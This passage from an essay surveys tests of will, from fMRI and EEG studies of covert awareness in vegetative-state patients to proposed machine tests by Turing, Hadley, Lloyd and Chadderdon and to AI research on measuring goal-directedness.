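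He and his colleagues described one in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Their patient was a woman who met the accepted criteria for a vegetative state, and the experiment went roughly like this:

1. With the patient in an fMRI scanner, tell her to imagine playing tennis, or to imagine visiting the rooms of her home.
2. After 30 seconds, tell her to relax.
3. Compare her brain activity during each task with her activity during rest.
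4. Compare these differences with those of healthy volunteers who follow the same instructions.

When the researchers asked the patient to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in her supplementary motor area. When they asked her to imagine walking through her house, it rose in three regions, including one that people use to navigate real or imaginary places. Her results were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 volunteers. Owen and colleagues said that this "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware", and that her decision to cooperate was a clear act of intention.

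The task is much like Berkeley's example of willing the image of a horse to mind. In Berkeley's day, only the person imagining could know about the image. The scanner would let other people detect such an act too, provided that the activity came from the patient's will.

### Whether the words were enough

Two comments published in *Science* in 2007 argued that the patient's brain activity might not have been voluntary. Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, pointed out that each instruction ended with a word for what she was supposed to imagine. Hearing that word might have triggered the activity unconsciously, without her taking the sentence as an instruction. He suggested playing her a plain statement, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis", or asking her to imagine visiting her home after playing tennis. If she understood the request, she should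 show the activity for the house, but if her brain merely reacted to the last word, she would show the activity for tennis.

Nachev and Husain (2007), in their *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, objected that someone who shows the same pattern of brain activity as healthy people imagining tennis is not necessarily imagining tennis. They cited many experiments in which people's brains responded in elaborate ways, without any intention, to things associated with an action. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said that if recognising words or responding to a command were enough for consciousness, the expert's computer would be conscious.

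Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The patient's brain activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest, and occurred in regions involved in imagining movements and places. They also tried a version of Greenberg's test, in which a healthy volunteer in the scanner heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything. The volunteer showed no sustained activity in the regions that had responded in the patient.

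The duration of the activity is weaker evidence than Owen and colleagues suggested. One line of a song can leave a tune in someone's head for minutes, whether or not they want it there. It is harder to explain why an automatic response would stop at the cue to rest, though the cue might have interrupted it.

The control experiment tested only one volunteer, who had a healthy brain. Its result makes it less likely that the word "tennis" triggers this response in people generally, but an injured brain might respond differently. The experiment also did not test the word "imagine", which was in the patient's instructions but not in the volunteer's sentences.

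Nachev and Husain had said that activation is not sufficient evidence unless somebody shows that it cannot occur without the conscious act. Owen and colleagues answered that no finite number of experiments could show this. That is a good answer to the strict demand, but Nachev and Husain had also proposed a practical comparison between "imagine playing tennis" and "do not imagine playing tennis". If activity followed only the first, the word "tennis" could not be the cause, because it occurs in both. Activity after both would tell us little, because conscious people also find it hard not to picture something when told not to.

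Their other objection, which bears more directly on the will, was that nobody can speak of a decision without evidence of choice. If the patient had shown no activity, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, without considering that she might have refused. By Reid's standard, she would also have needed the power not to imagine tennis, and the experiment did not show that she had it.

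### Answering yes or no

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and their colleagues reported the same imagery tests on 54 patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states, in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*. Five patients responded, and the researchers then asked one of them six questions with known answers. They told the patient to imagine tennis for one answer and moving around a house for the other. The patient answered five questions correctly, and there was almost no activity after the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time.

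*Cogito ergo sum by MRI*, an editorial on the study, repeated Nachev and Husain's objection and allowed that the scans might be only "a shadow on a wall". It found the patient who answered questions more persuasive. This seems right, because a question about whether somebody has a brother mentions neither tennis nor a house, so a single word could hardly set off the correct image. To answer, the patient has to understand the question, remember the answer and which image stands for it, and keep that image in mind until it is time to stop.

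The answers also partly meet the complaint about choice, since the patient produced one kind of activity or the other depending on what was true. They still don't show that the patient could have refused to answer, or lied. This evidence concerns only one person, so for the other four who responded to the imagery tasks, the objection about automatic responses is about as strong as it was in 2007.

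Relias Media's *Sometimes Coma Is Not a Coma* describes a method the same research group tried later, which relies on attention instead of imagery. Patients hear a question such as "Is your name Steven?", then a voice repeating "yes" for 22 seconds and "no" for the next 22, mixed with spoken numbers as distractions. They have to attend to the word that answers the question. Patients hear both words whatever the answer is, so hearing alone cannot explain why the brain responds more to one. But a question might make its answer stand out automatically, as people's own names do at a noisy party. If so, the patient would have understood the question without necessarily choosing to answer it.

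### Electrodes at the bedside

Many patients cannot go into a scanner, for instance because they have metal implants or cannot lie flat. EEG is cheaper, and staff can bring it to the bed. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues used it to record 16 vegetative patients while asking them to imagine squeezing their right hand or moving their toes. The researchers trained a computer program to identify from the recordings which movement each patient had been asked to imagine. The program did better than chance for three patients, and the researchers took this as evidence that they were aware.

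Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*. They concluded that the statistics and methods were flawed in several ways, according to Medical Xpress' *Science needs a second opinion* (2013). Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013) replied in the same issue of *The Lancet*.

Suppose a patient becomes drowsier over half an hour, and most of the instructions about the hand happen to come early. A program in this kind of study could then tell the two tasks apart by how drowsy the patient was, even if the patient had not understood a word. Healthy volunteers are less likely to expose this mistake, because they really are doing the tasks. Two groups of specialists disagreed about whether the same experiment had found three aware people, so a positive result depends heavily on the analysis behind it.

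The next year, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, changed the task. They asked a patient whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years to try to move his left and right hands, and presented his EEG as evidence that he did try. This is closer to what philosophers have meant by a volition, because a person who tries to move a hand wants it to move, whereas people imagine a tennis match instead of playing one. If Cruse and colleagues interpreted the recordings correctly, this patient willed a movement that did not happen, like the man with the trapped arm in William James's example.

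### The 2024 study

Most of these studies were small and came from a single centre. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data from 353 adults tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Patients have cognitive motor dissociation if they show no response to commands at the bedside but do respond in an fMRI or EEG test. Trained staff first examined everyone with a standard behavioural scale, without knowing the results of the brain tests. The brain-test tasks included imagining playing tennis, and trying to open and close a hand or imagining doing so.

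| Behaviour at the bedside | Patients | Responded in fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| **All without visible responses to commands** | **241** | **60 (25%)** |
| Minimally conscious, following commands or speaking | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |
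| **All with visible responses to commands** | **112** | **43 (38%)** |

The main result is that one in four patients who seemed unable to follow commands did so in a brain test. People sometimes overstate it slightly. *Can she hear me?* states that up to one in four patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, another name for the vegetative state, may respond in this way. In Bodien and colleagues' data, the figure for coma and the vegetative state together was one in five. The other 32 patients already showed some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following things with their eyes.

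We also cannot tell from the study how common this is among all such patients, because everyone with a long-standing injury had survived it and had access to a specialist centre. The rate ranged from 2 per cent at one site to 45 per cent at another, and the sites used different tasks, equipment and methods of analysis. It also varied with the cause of the injury. Among patients without visible responses, 39 of 108 with a traumatic brain injury responded in a brain test, compared with 4 of 45 whose brains had lost oxygen, for instance through cardiac arrest.

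The patients in the lower half of the table could follow a command or communicate in front of an examiner. More surprisingly, over 60 per cent of them showed no sign of following commands in the brain tests. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tests are harder. A patient can squeeze a hand in a moment, but to imagine squeezing it for the scanner they must remember the instruction and keep going for minutes, and these patients' alertness comes and goes. The centres had also set their methods to avoid false positives, which made real responses easier to miss. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass the centres' tests, with pass rates of 70 to 100 per cent.

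These misses are also evidence against the automatic-response objection. Patients who can follow commands hear the same words as everyone else, so if the words alone usually produced the activity, most of these patients should have shown it. Their injuries might have damaged whatever produces the automatic response, but it would be odd if this had happened to more than half of a group that was generally doing better than the others. The data make it unlikely that words regularly produce a positive result in people who aren't trying, though automatic activity remains possible in a few patients.

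The fMRI and EEG results hardly agreed. Bodien and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two tests agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For fMRI against EEG, it was between 0.02 and 0.04. Agreement would be poor if each test missed most of the patients it is meant to detect, on different occasions, but also if the positive results were largely errors, and kappa does not distinguish these cases.

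Of the 79 patients without visible responses who had both fMRI and EEG tests, 36 (46 per cent) passed at least one, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG. Some of this difference probably comes from which centres gave both tests, and a second test also gives a patient another chance to pass by accident.

A more recent study used light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* reports usable recordings from 36 patients with new brain injuries and 19 healthy volunteers as they heard commands to move. The recordings showed a response in 18 of the volunteers, 8 of 13 minimally conscious patients, and 8 of 23 patients who seemed entirely unresponsive. The equipment is portable, which would help most hospitals more than another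 scanner. But because the last group was small, the true response rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent.

Unresponsive patients who passed this test had about three times the odds of following commands within a week, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 15.8, so the study is also compatible with no link. Earlier work cited by Bodien and colleagues found that patients with cognitive motor dissociation recovered faster and were doing better after a year. This suggests that the tests detect something real about the brain. It is less clear that they detect awareness, since a less damaged brain would be more likely both to recover and to respond automatically.

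### What a failed test is worth

Suppose a relative hears that a patient showed no response in the scanner. How much should this change anyone's mind? The answer depends on how likely it was beforehand that the patient could follow commands (*p*), how often the test detects people who can (*s*), and how often it gives a positive result for people who cannot (*f*). By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a patient with a negative result can follow commands after all is

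*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

We can use 38 per cent for the detection rate, *s*, the rate among patients who were visibly following commands or communicating. For illustration, we can assume that 40 per cent of patients can follow commands (*p*) and that 5 per cent of those who cannot get a false positive (*f*). Of 1,000 patients, 400 can follow commands. The test detects 152 of them and misses 248. Of the 600 who cannot, 30 get a false positive and 570 a correct negative. So 818 patients get a negative result, and 248 of them, about 30 per cent, can follow commands.

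The negative result has therefore lowered the probability from 40 per cent to 30. A positive result would raise it from 40 per cent to about 84, because 152 of the 182 positives are real. The table shows how this changes if the test is better or worse at detecting people, with *p* and *f* as before.

| Detection rate | Probability after a negative | Probability after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 73% |
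| 38% | 30% | 84% |
| 90% | 7% | 92% |

The assumption of 40 per cent has some basis. In Bodien and colleagues' study, 20 per cent of the patients in a coma or vegetative state had a positive result. If the test detects 38 per cent of those who can follow commands and wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the others, then about 45 per cent of these patients could follow commands, and the test missed most of them. But this estimate assumes that the test works as well on patients who cannot show that they follow commands as on patients who can, and nobody can check this.

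The false-positive rate is the most doubtful number. Five per cent is a reasonable guess for statistical accidents, but it does not allow for automatic responses. If 20 per cent of patients who cannot follow commands responded automatically or by accident, a positive result would raise the probability only to about 56 per cent. To measure the rate properly, researchers would need patients they knew to be unaware, but the tests exist because researchers cannot identify such patients from their behaviour.

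The calculation is also about following commands, which is not quite the same as being aware. If willing must be conscious, as Bayne argues, then a patient who really follows a command is aware. But an aware patient may be unable to follow commands. The patient might feel pain and hear voices but no longer understand language, or be too confused to keep up a task for 30 seconds. A negative result is therefore even weaker evidence against awareness than against the ability to follow commands.

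A negative result still has some value, because several together are stronger evidence than one. If a patient failed three tests with these error rates, and the failures were independent, the probability would fall from 40 per cent to about 16. In practice the failures are probably not independent, because a deaf patient would fail every spoken test, as would a patient who understood every word but did not want to cooperate.

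## Tests of will proposed for machines, 2005–2013

A paralysed patient may will things without being able to show it, whereas an engineer can build a machine that looks wilful whether or not it wills anything. People often argue that machines have no will because they only follow orders. Ada Lovelace gave a version of this reason in the 1840s, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

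### Turing's answer to Lovelace

The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced his test of whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He accepted that she had no reason, from what she knew, to expect more from the Engine. But he disagreed with people who took her to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

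A critic might say that such surprises reflect Turing's carelessness and are no credit to the machine. Turing answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental effort whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. This is true, but the comparison with a book counts against him, because when a detective story surprises its reader, we credit the author.

Turing also described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would do with a new number. He was answering the argument that human beings cannot be machines because nobody can write down rules that cover everything they do. The program followed fixed rules that an observer could hardly have discovered, so our failure to find the laws of human behaviour doesn't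 show that there are none. For the same reason, being unable to predict what something will do doesn't show that it has a will.

In a BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), Turing said that a machine that imitated a brain would have to appear to have free will. He suggested connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but added that this wasn't really necessary, since a machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He thought that either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we have free will but our behaviour cannot reveal it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a person would be a sham. Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

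He also returned to Lovelace in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he compared a programmer to someone who plants a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. That seems reasonable for the particular thing the machine did, but it doesn't fully answer Lovelace. A programmer may not foresee a chess program's best move, but the programmer gave it the aim of winning. Having a will of one's own seems to involve some choice over one's aims, and finding an unexpected way to achieve someone else's aim is not evidence of that choice.

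### The visitor from space

The physicist Mark Hadley thinks that a lack of objective tests has held back the study of free will. Hadley's *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when a customer inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. If cogs inside make it drink on every second go and every seventh go, but not on multiples of fourteen, then in the first fourteen goes it drinks on numbers 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12. A customer who had watched six goes would conclude that it drinks every other time, and would be wrong about the seventh. With ten cogs and ten possible gear ratios for each, the automaton could have ten billion internal states, and no customer could predict what it would do.

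Everything in that automaton follows from the arrangement of its cogs, but true randomness doesn't seem to produce a will either. A Geiger counter clicks in response to radioactive decay, and according to quantum theory nobody could predict the moment of a decay even with complete information. Yet Hadley points out that nobody thinks a Geiger counter has free will. He makes a similar objection to Brembs's use of spontaneity in animals, since a complicated deterministic system can be just as unpredictable.

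He goes further and claims that no test of an agent's decisions could show that they were undetermined. We could record a series of random numbers from a quantum source and cut them into a gear wheel. An automaton with that wheel would make the same decisions as one driven by the quantum source, even though the wheel fixed them all in advance. The argument is convincing as long as we look only at a finite list of decisions. But a wheel could also reproduce the record of a careful planner, so the argument shows that any such record proves little about the mechanism behind it, and we might learn more by examining the mechanism itself.

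People can also be predictable when they act freely. In *A Turing test for free will*, the American physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) recalls that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He admits that his wife knew what he would order. It would be odd to conclude from her correct prediction that he had no will. So unpredictability is neither necessary for a will nor enough to establish one.

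In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) proposes that an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. For example, an agent drives when it rains, cycles when the sky is grey and walks when the weather is nice. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but then something triggers a random choice between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. If the four are equally likely, it has a 75 per cent chance of changing its plan. Sanchis argues that the predictable part alone would be like an accounting program, and the random part alone would be erratic. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why combining them should produce free will. The agent has no reason to stay where it is on a sunny day, and if it does, it seems to have lost control of its plan.

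Hadley's own test begins with a visitor who steps out of a rocket in something like a spacesuit. We cannot tell by looking whether it is a living creature or an automaton built by an advanced species. It walks about, sets up experiments and learns our language. Asking it whether it has free will would not settle the question, because a programmer could easily make a robot say yes. Hadley uses an alien because people usually assume that humans have free will and metal objects do not. With the alien, they need a test they would be willing to apply to both.

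Hadley suggests challenging the machine to do something it would hardly ever do otherwise, such as going close to a fire. A single response would prove little, but if such challenges regularly change what the machine does, he concludes that it could have done otherwise on other occasions too. People do something similar when they insist that they could have signed a letter with the wrong hand, and then do it.

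He then describes a deterministic machine that would pass. It adds up how well each option serves its goals, one of which is "independence", which it satisfies by responding to challenges. Suppose signing with the right hand scores 10 for neatness and speed, and signing with the left scores 2. The machine normally signs with its right hand. If somebody asks whether it has to use that hand, independence adds 9 to the left hand's score, and the left hand wins by 11 to 10. Hadley thinks that such a machine would have free will in the ordinary sense, and that if it could challenge itself and remember the results, it would come to believe that it had free will.

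The test rewards suggestibility. A machine that did whatever anyone dared it to do would pass easily, while a sensible person who refused to go near the fire would fail, even though we usually think that someone who can resist a dare has the stronger will. Hadley could reply that such a person would accept some other challenge, but then we need to know which refusals count. A similar problem came up with patients in scanners, because refusing to imagine tennis would have looked the same as being unable to.

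### Conway and Kochen's free will theorem

Some people still hoped that quantum physics would make room for the will. According to Lloyd, the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1928 that science no longer had to oppose free will, because physics was no longer committed to deterministic laws. The physicist A. H. Compton suggested how tiny quantum events might be amplified until they affected the brain, but both men later backtracked.

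In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published what they called the free will theorem. It has three assumptions about physics and one about experimenters, which are roughly these:

1. For a certain kind of particle, physicists can measure the square of its spin along three directions at right angles. Two of the answers are always 1 and the other is 0.
2. Physicists can prepare pairs of these particles that always give the same answer when measured along the same direction, however far apart they are.
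3. Information cannot travel faster than some finite speed, so a particle's answer cannot depend on what a distant experimenter has only just chosen to measure.
4. The experimenters can choose their directions freely, in the sense that the past does not determine their choices.

Suppose the past did determine the measurement results. One experimenter measures a particle along a single direction, while a distant colleague measures its twin along three. The first particle's result cannot depend on the colleague's choices, because no information about them has reached it. The twin's result must match whenever the directions match, so its result for a direction cannot depend on which other two the colleague measured with it. Every direction would therefore need a predetermined result of 1 or 0, with exactly one 0 among any three directions at right angles. Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved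 in 1967 that this is impossible, because even with a few dozen well-chosen directions, every way of assigning the numbers breaks the rule somewhere. So if the four assumptions are true, the past does not determine the results.

Conway and Kochen concluded that if people have free will, particles have "their own small share" of it. For both people and particles, "free" here means only that the past doesn't determine what happens. Lloyd calls the remark whimsical and thinks the theorem is mainly about how hard it is to reconcile deterministic versions of quantum mechanics with relativity. A particle whose response is undetermined is not trying to achieve anything, and it doesn't try another way when it fails. If its response counted as an act of will, every click of Hadley's Geiger counter would count as one too.

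The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the experimenters are free. Someone who thinks that the past determines everything people do can reject the fourth assumption, and the argument about particles then fails. Nor does the theorem show that quantum events affect human decisions. Even if they did, it is unclear how they would help. As Lloyd remarks, people toss a coin when they can't make up their minds, and the coin settles the matter instead of them.

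### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

Lloyd thought that the feeling of freedom comes from the limits of reasoning and would arise even in a fully deterministic world. He used "decider" to mean anything that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision, and he assumed that a computer could in principle simulate this process. The assumption covers human beings if their brains obey the known laws of physics, which computers can simulate.

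Lloyd bases his argument on the halting problem. In the 1930s Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. A decider that runs for ever never reaches a decision, so Lloyd infers that no general method for predicting decisions can exist.

To see why, suppose that somebody did have a program that could always predict how any decider would answer any yes-or-no question. We number the deciders and the questions and put the predictions in a table, which might begin like this:

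| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | No |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

We can use the prediction program to build a contrary decider. On question 1 it gives the opposite of decider 1's answer, on question 2 the opposite of decider 2's, and so on. (If the program predicts that a decider will never answer, the contrary decider answers yes.) Its answers begin No, Yes, No, and it differs from every decider in the table on at least one question. But it is a decider too, so it must have its own row in the table, say row 50. On question 50 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so the prediction program cannot exist.

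Real deciders don't have unlimited time, so Lloyd gives a second version that limits the number of computing steps and counts silence after that as a no. Anyone can then predict a decision by simulating the decider until its time runs out. But no general method can always finish within the number of steps the deciders have. If one could, the contrary decider would also finish in time, and the contradiction would return. Lloyd sums this up by saying that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

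These results show only that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes fail or take longer than the decider. Some decisions can still be easy to foresee. Lloyd's wife, for example, apparently needed very little computation to predict his lunch. Lloyd claims at one point that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but the proof doesn't cover averages. It also counts steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer could still finish first. Lloyd himself imagines a machine that simulates your brain and announces your decision before you reach it, which he thinks would be demoralizing.

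His test consists of four questions that a decider puts to itself, in this order:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says one that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider but cannot model itself, so it fails at the third question. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system would pass. It decides which apps run and how much memory they get, it has to allow for its own needs, and it cannot predict the outcome before running its procedures.

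The weakest step is from being unable to foresee a decision to feeling free in making it. If somebody asks you whether 391 is prime, you take in the question, reason about it and answer yes or no. You probably can't foresee your answer without doing the work. (It isn't prime, since 17 times 23 is 391.) But you don't feel that the answer is up to you. Something else must contribute to the feeling of freedom, perhaps the thought that your decision depends on what you want.

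Lloyd says that passing the test does not imply consciousness. An operating system needs only enough self-reference to assign itself memory and processing time, which he calls "a far cry from full self-consciousness". He also says that something with free will need not be conscious in any human sense. The test was not meant to help an outside observer either. A very simple device could print "yes, yes, yes, no" in reply to any four questions, and Lloyd replies that a decider that cheats harms only itself. That makes sense if the point is to examine one's own sense of freedom, but it means that we cannot use the test to find out which other things have a will.

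### Chadderdon's scale

A test that an observer can apply has to look at what a system does. George Chadderdon of Indiana University published one in *Assessing Machine Volition* (2008) that gives grades instead of a pass or fail. He defines volition as "the capacity for adaptive decision-making", where "adaptive" means that the choices help the system reach its goals, whether or not it learns from them.

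Chadderdon proposed a scale because any single dividing line seemed wrong. If volition is just acting differently in similar surroundings, thermostats and video game characters have as much of it as people do. If it requires thinking a plan through in words, only humans have it. He therefore arranged the abilities in an order that roughly follows animal evolution.

| Level | Test for reaching it | Example |
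|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | None, since everything starts here | Rock |
| 0.1 | Does it act without obvious outside prompting? | Clock |
| 0.2 | Do its surroundings change what it does? | Running car engine |
| 1.0 | Does it seem to approach or avoid anything? | Heat-seeking missile |
| 1.1 | Do its goals change with its surroundings or internal state? | Insect |
| 2.0 | Does it learn new things to approach or avoid? | Simple animal that learns preferences |
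| 2.1 | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animal that remembers a signal after it has gone |
| 2.2 | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Jay that remembers where it hid food |
| 2.3 | Can it compare several options without trying them? | Animal that plans a route |
| 3.0 | Does it send social signals and respond to them? | Dog |
| 3.1 | Can it pick up objects and move them around? | Chimpanzee |
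| 3.2 | Does it use language with grammar as well as meaning? | People before writing |
| 3.3 | Does it store knowledge in symbols outside itself? | People with writing |

An examiner starts at the bottom level and goes up until the answer is no, and the system's rating is the last level at which the answer was yes. In supplementary material, Chadderdon applies the test to a ghost from the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player steers a character round a maze while four ghosts chase it. The ghost moves by itself, so it reaches level 0.1. It changes direction when the player does, which gives it 0.2, and it is trying to catch the player, which gives it 1.0. If the player eats a special pellet, the ghost runs away instead, so its goal depends on the situation and it reaches 1.1. The next level requires learning, but the ghost keeps chasing and fleeing in the same ways however long we watch,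 so it stays at 1.1.

That puts it level with insects and single-celled organisms, although Chadderdon notes that some insects can learn. Chimpanzees reach 3.1 but go no higher, because wild chimpanzees don't seem to use grammar. As evidence that chimpanzees can compare options, Chadderdon cites one named Julia, who had to open a series of locked boxes, each containing the key to another, to reach food. She chose the correct key the first time, so she had apparently worked through the sequence before she started.

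The scale has advantages over a yes-or-no test. Two people who disagree about whether the ghost has a will can still agree that it pursues goals and doesn't learn, and they know what evidence would change its rating. Chadderdon also hoped that engineers could use the levels as a plan, for example by building learning before deliberation. He calls the step to learning the "Great Divide" of volition, which is close to where Romanes drew the line for mind.

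But a single order of levels produces some strange results. A chess program compares possible moves without making them, as the test for level 2.3 requires. Chadderdon says it could still belong at level 0.0, with rocks, because it sits idle until somebody presses a key. The same goes for the chatbots of his day. If so, we could raise the chess program to the insects' level by adding a timer that starts games, although this hardly seems to give it much more will.

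People with disabilities also show the problem. Someone who can talk but cannot move their arms would fail the test for level 3.1 and be rated with dogs. A patient who could only imagine playing tennis might not get past the first question. Chadderdon counts covert acts, such as shifting one's attention, as possible choices, so he could reply that the patient is acting. An examiner would then need a brain scanner for the lowest levels, where the tests were supposed to be easy. Chadderdon concedes that several separate measures might be better than a single line, and calls this one of the most legitimate objections to his scale.

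### Leaving out awareness

Chadderdon left awareness out of his definition partly because it is hard to measure, except in people who can report it. Leaving it out avoids the circularity of older definitions of will, but it also means that having a will no longer guarantees having a mind. On his scale, a missile that steers towards an aircraft has a little volition, and he accepts that a system could reach many of the levels without being aware of anything.

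He tries to bring awareness back in above level 2.0. There, he suggests, conscious experience may be an essential part of making decisions, because people can do familiar things automatically but need to be conscious when something goes wrong or the situation is new. If so, a machine that could deliberate would probably be about as conscious as a non-primate mammal. But the evidence for this comes from humans, and as with the program that could pass the devaluation test, we can learn little from it about whether a machine would need experience to do the same thing.

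Chadderdon's reply depends on functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind is determined by how it is organised, not what it is made of. On this view, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. But his tests mostly examine what a system can do, and two systems organised very differently might do the same thing. He allows that an examiner may sometimes have to look inside, for example to tell whether an animal deliberated or had simply learned what to do. A functionalist would presumably have to look inside for consciousness too, and would need to know what to look for.

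By contrast, Yurchenko (2022), in *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, treats consciousness and volition as intrinsically linked and holds that computers have neither. He defines volition as the ability to make free decisions that the past has not already determined. This definition fits the ordinary idea of a will better than Chadderdon's does, but it is much harder to test because, as Hadley's gear wheel showed, determined decisions can look exactly like undetermined ones.

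Chadderdon thinks that if machines behaved enough like living things, there might be little use in distinguishing simulated volition from real volition. That is probably true for someone who wants to predict a machine or build a better one, but less convincing for someone who wants to know whether the machine minds being stopped from reaching its goal.

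## Measuring goals in AI systems, 2018–2026

On Chadderdon's scale, a missile ranks above a running car engine because it seems to approach something, and people can disagree about such impressions. From 2018, AI researchers tried to replace these impressions with a calculation, because a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous. Most of them started from Dennett's intentional stance and looked for a way to tell when describing a system as having goals helps an observer predict what it will do.

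### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A device description says how the system reacts to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds, and then works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on each. By Bayes' theorem,

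P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over a list of possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether the movements of a triangle on a grid were better described as those of an agent or a device. The grid contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took the best route there, apart from occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favoured by about 940 to 1. It was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then went to another was classified as an agent only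 if the calculation allowed for changes of goal. One that ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, was classified as a device.

The calculation also gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random was a device. Neither description predicted the triangle's moves well, but the calculation allows only these two answers. The result therefore shows which description is better, even when both are poor.

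A system can also count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Saying that it wants to win is much simpler than describing it as a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Like Dennett, they consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

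### Acting differently when the effects change

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but only by accident. They defined agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

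The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses to go left, the chance is 0.3.

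If somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse is an agent, it will switch to left once it has time to learn this. Hershberger's retreating food cup was a similar test, which his chicks mostly failed.

A thermostat fails too, because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which rewards shape what the program does. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt once training stops.

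This gives some support to people who say that a machine's purposes belong to its makers. But a system with fixed programming may still take in new information about its situation. The internal settings of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, normally stay the same after training. Yet if you tell the model that the button marked "left" now moves things to the right, it may well press the other button. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it would then be an agent with respect to changes it can learn about by being told.

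### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition is binary, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

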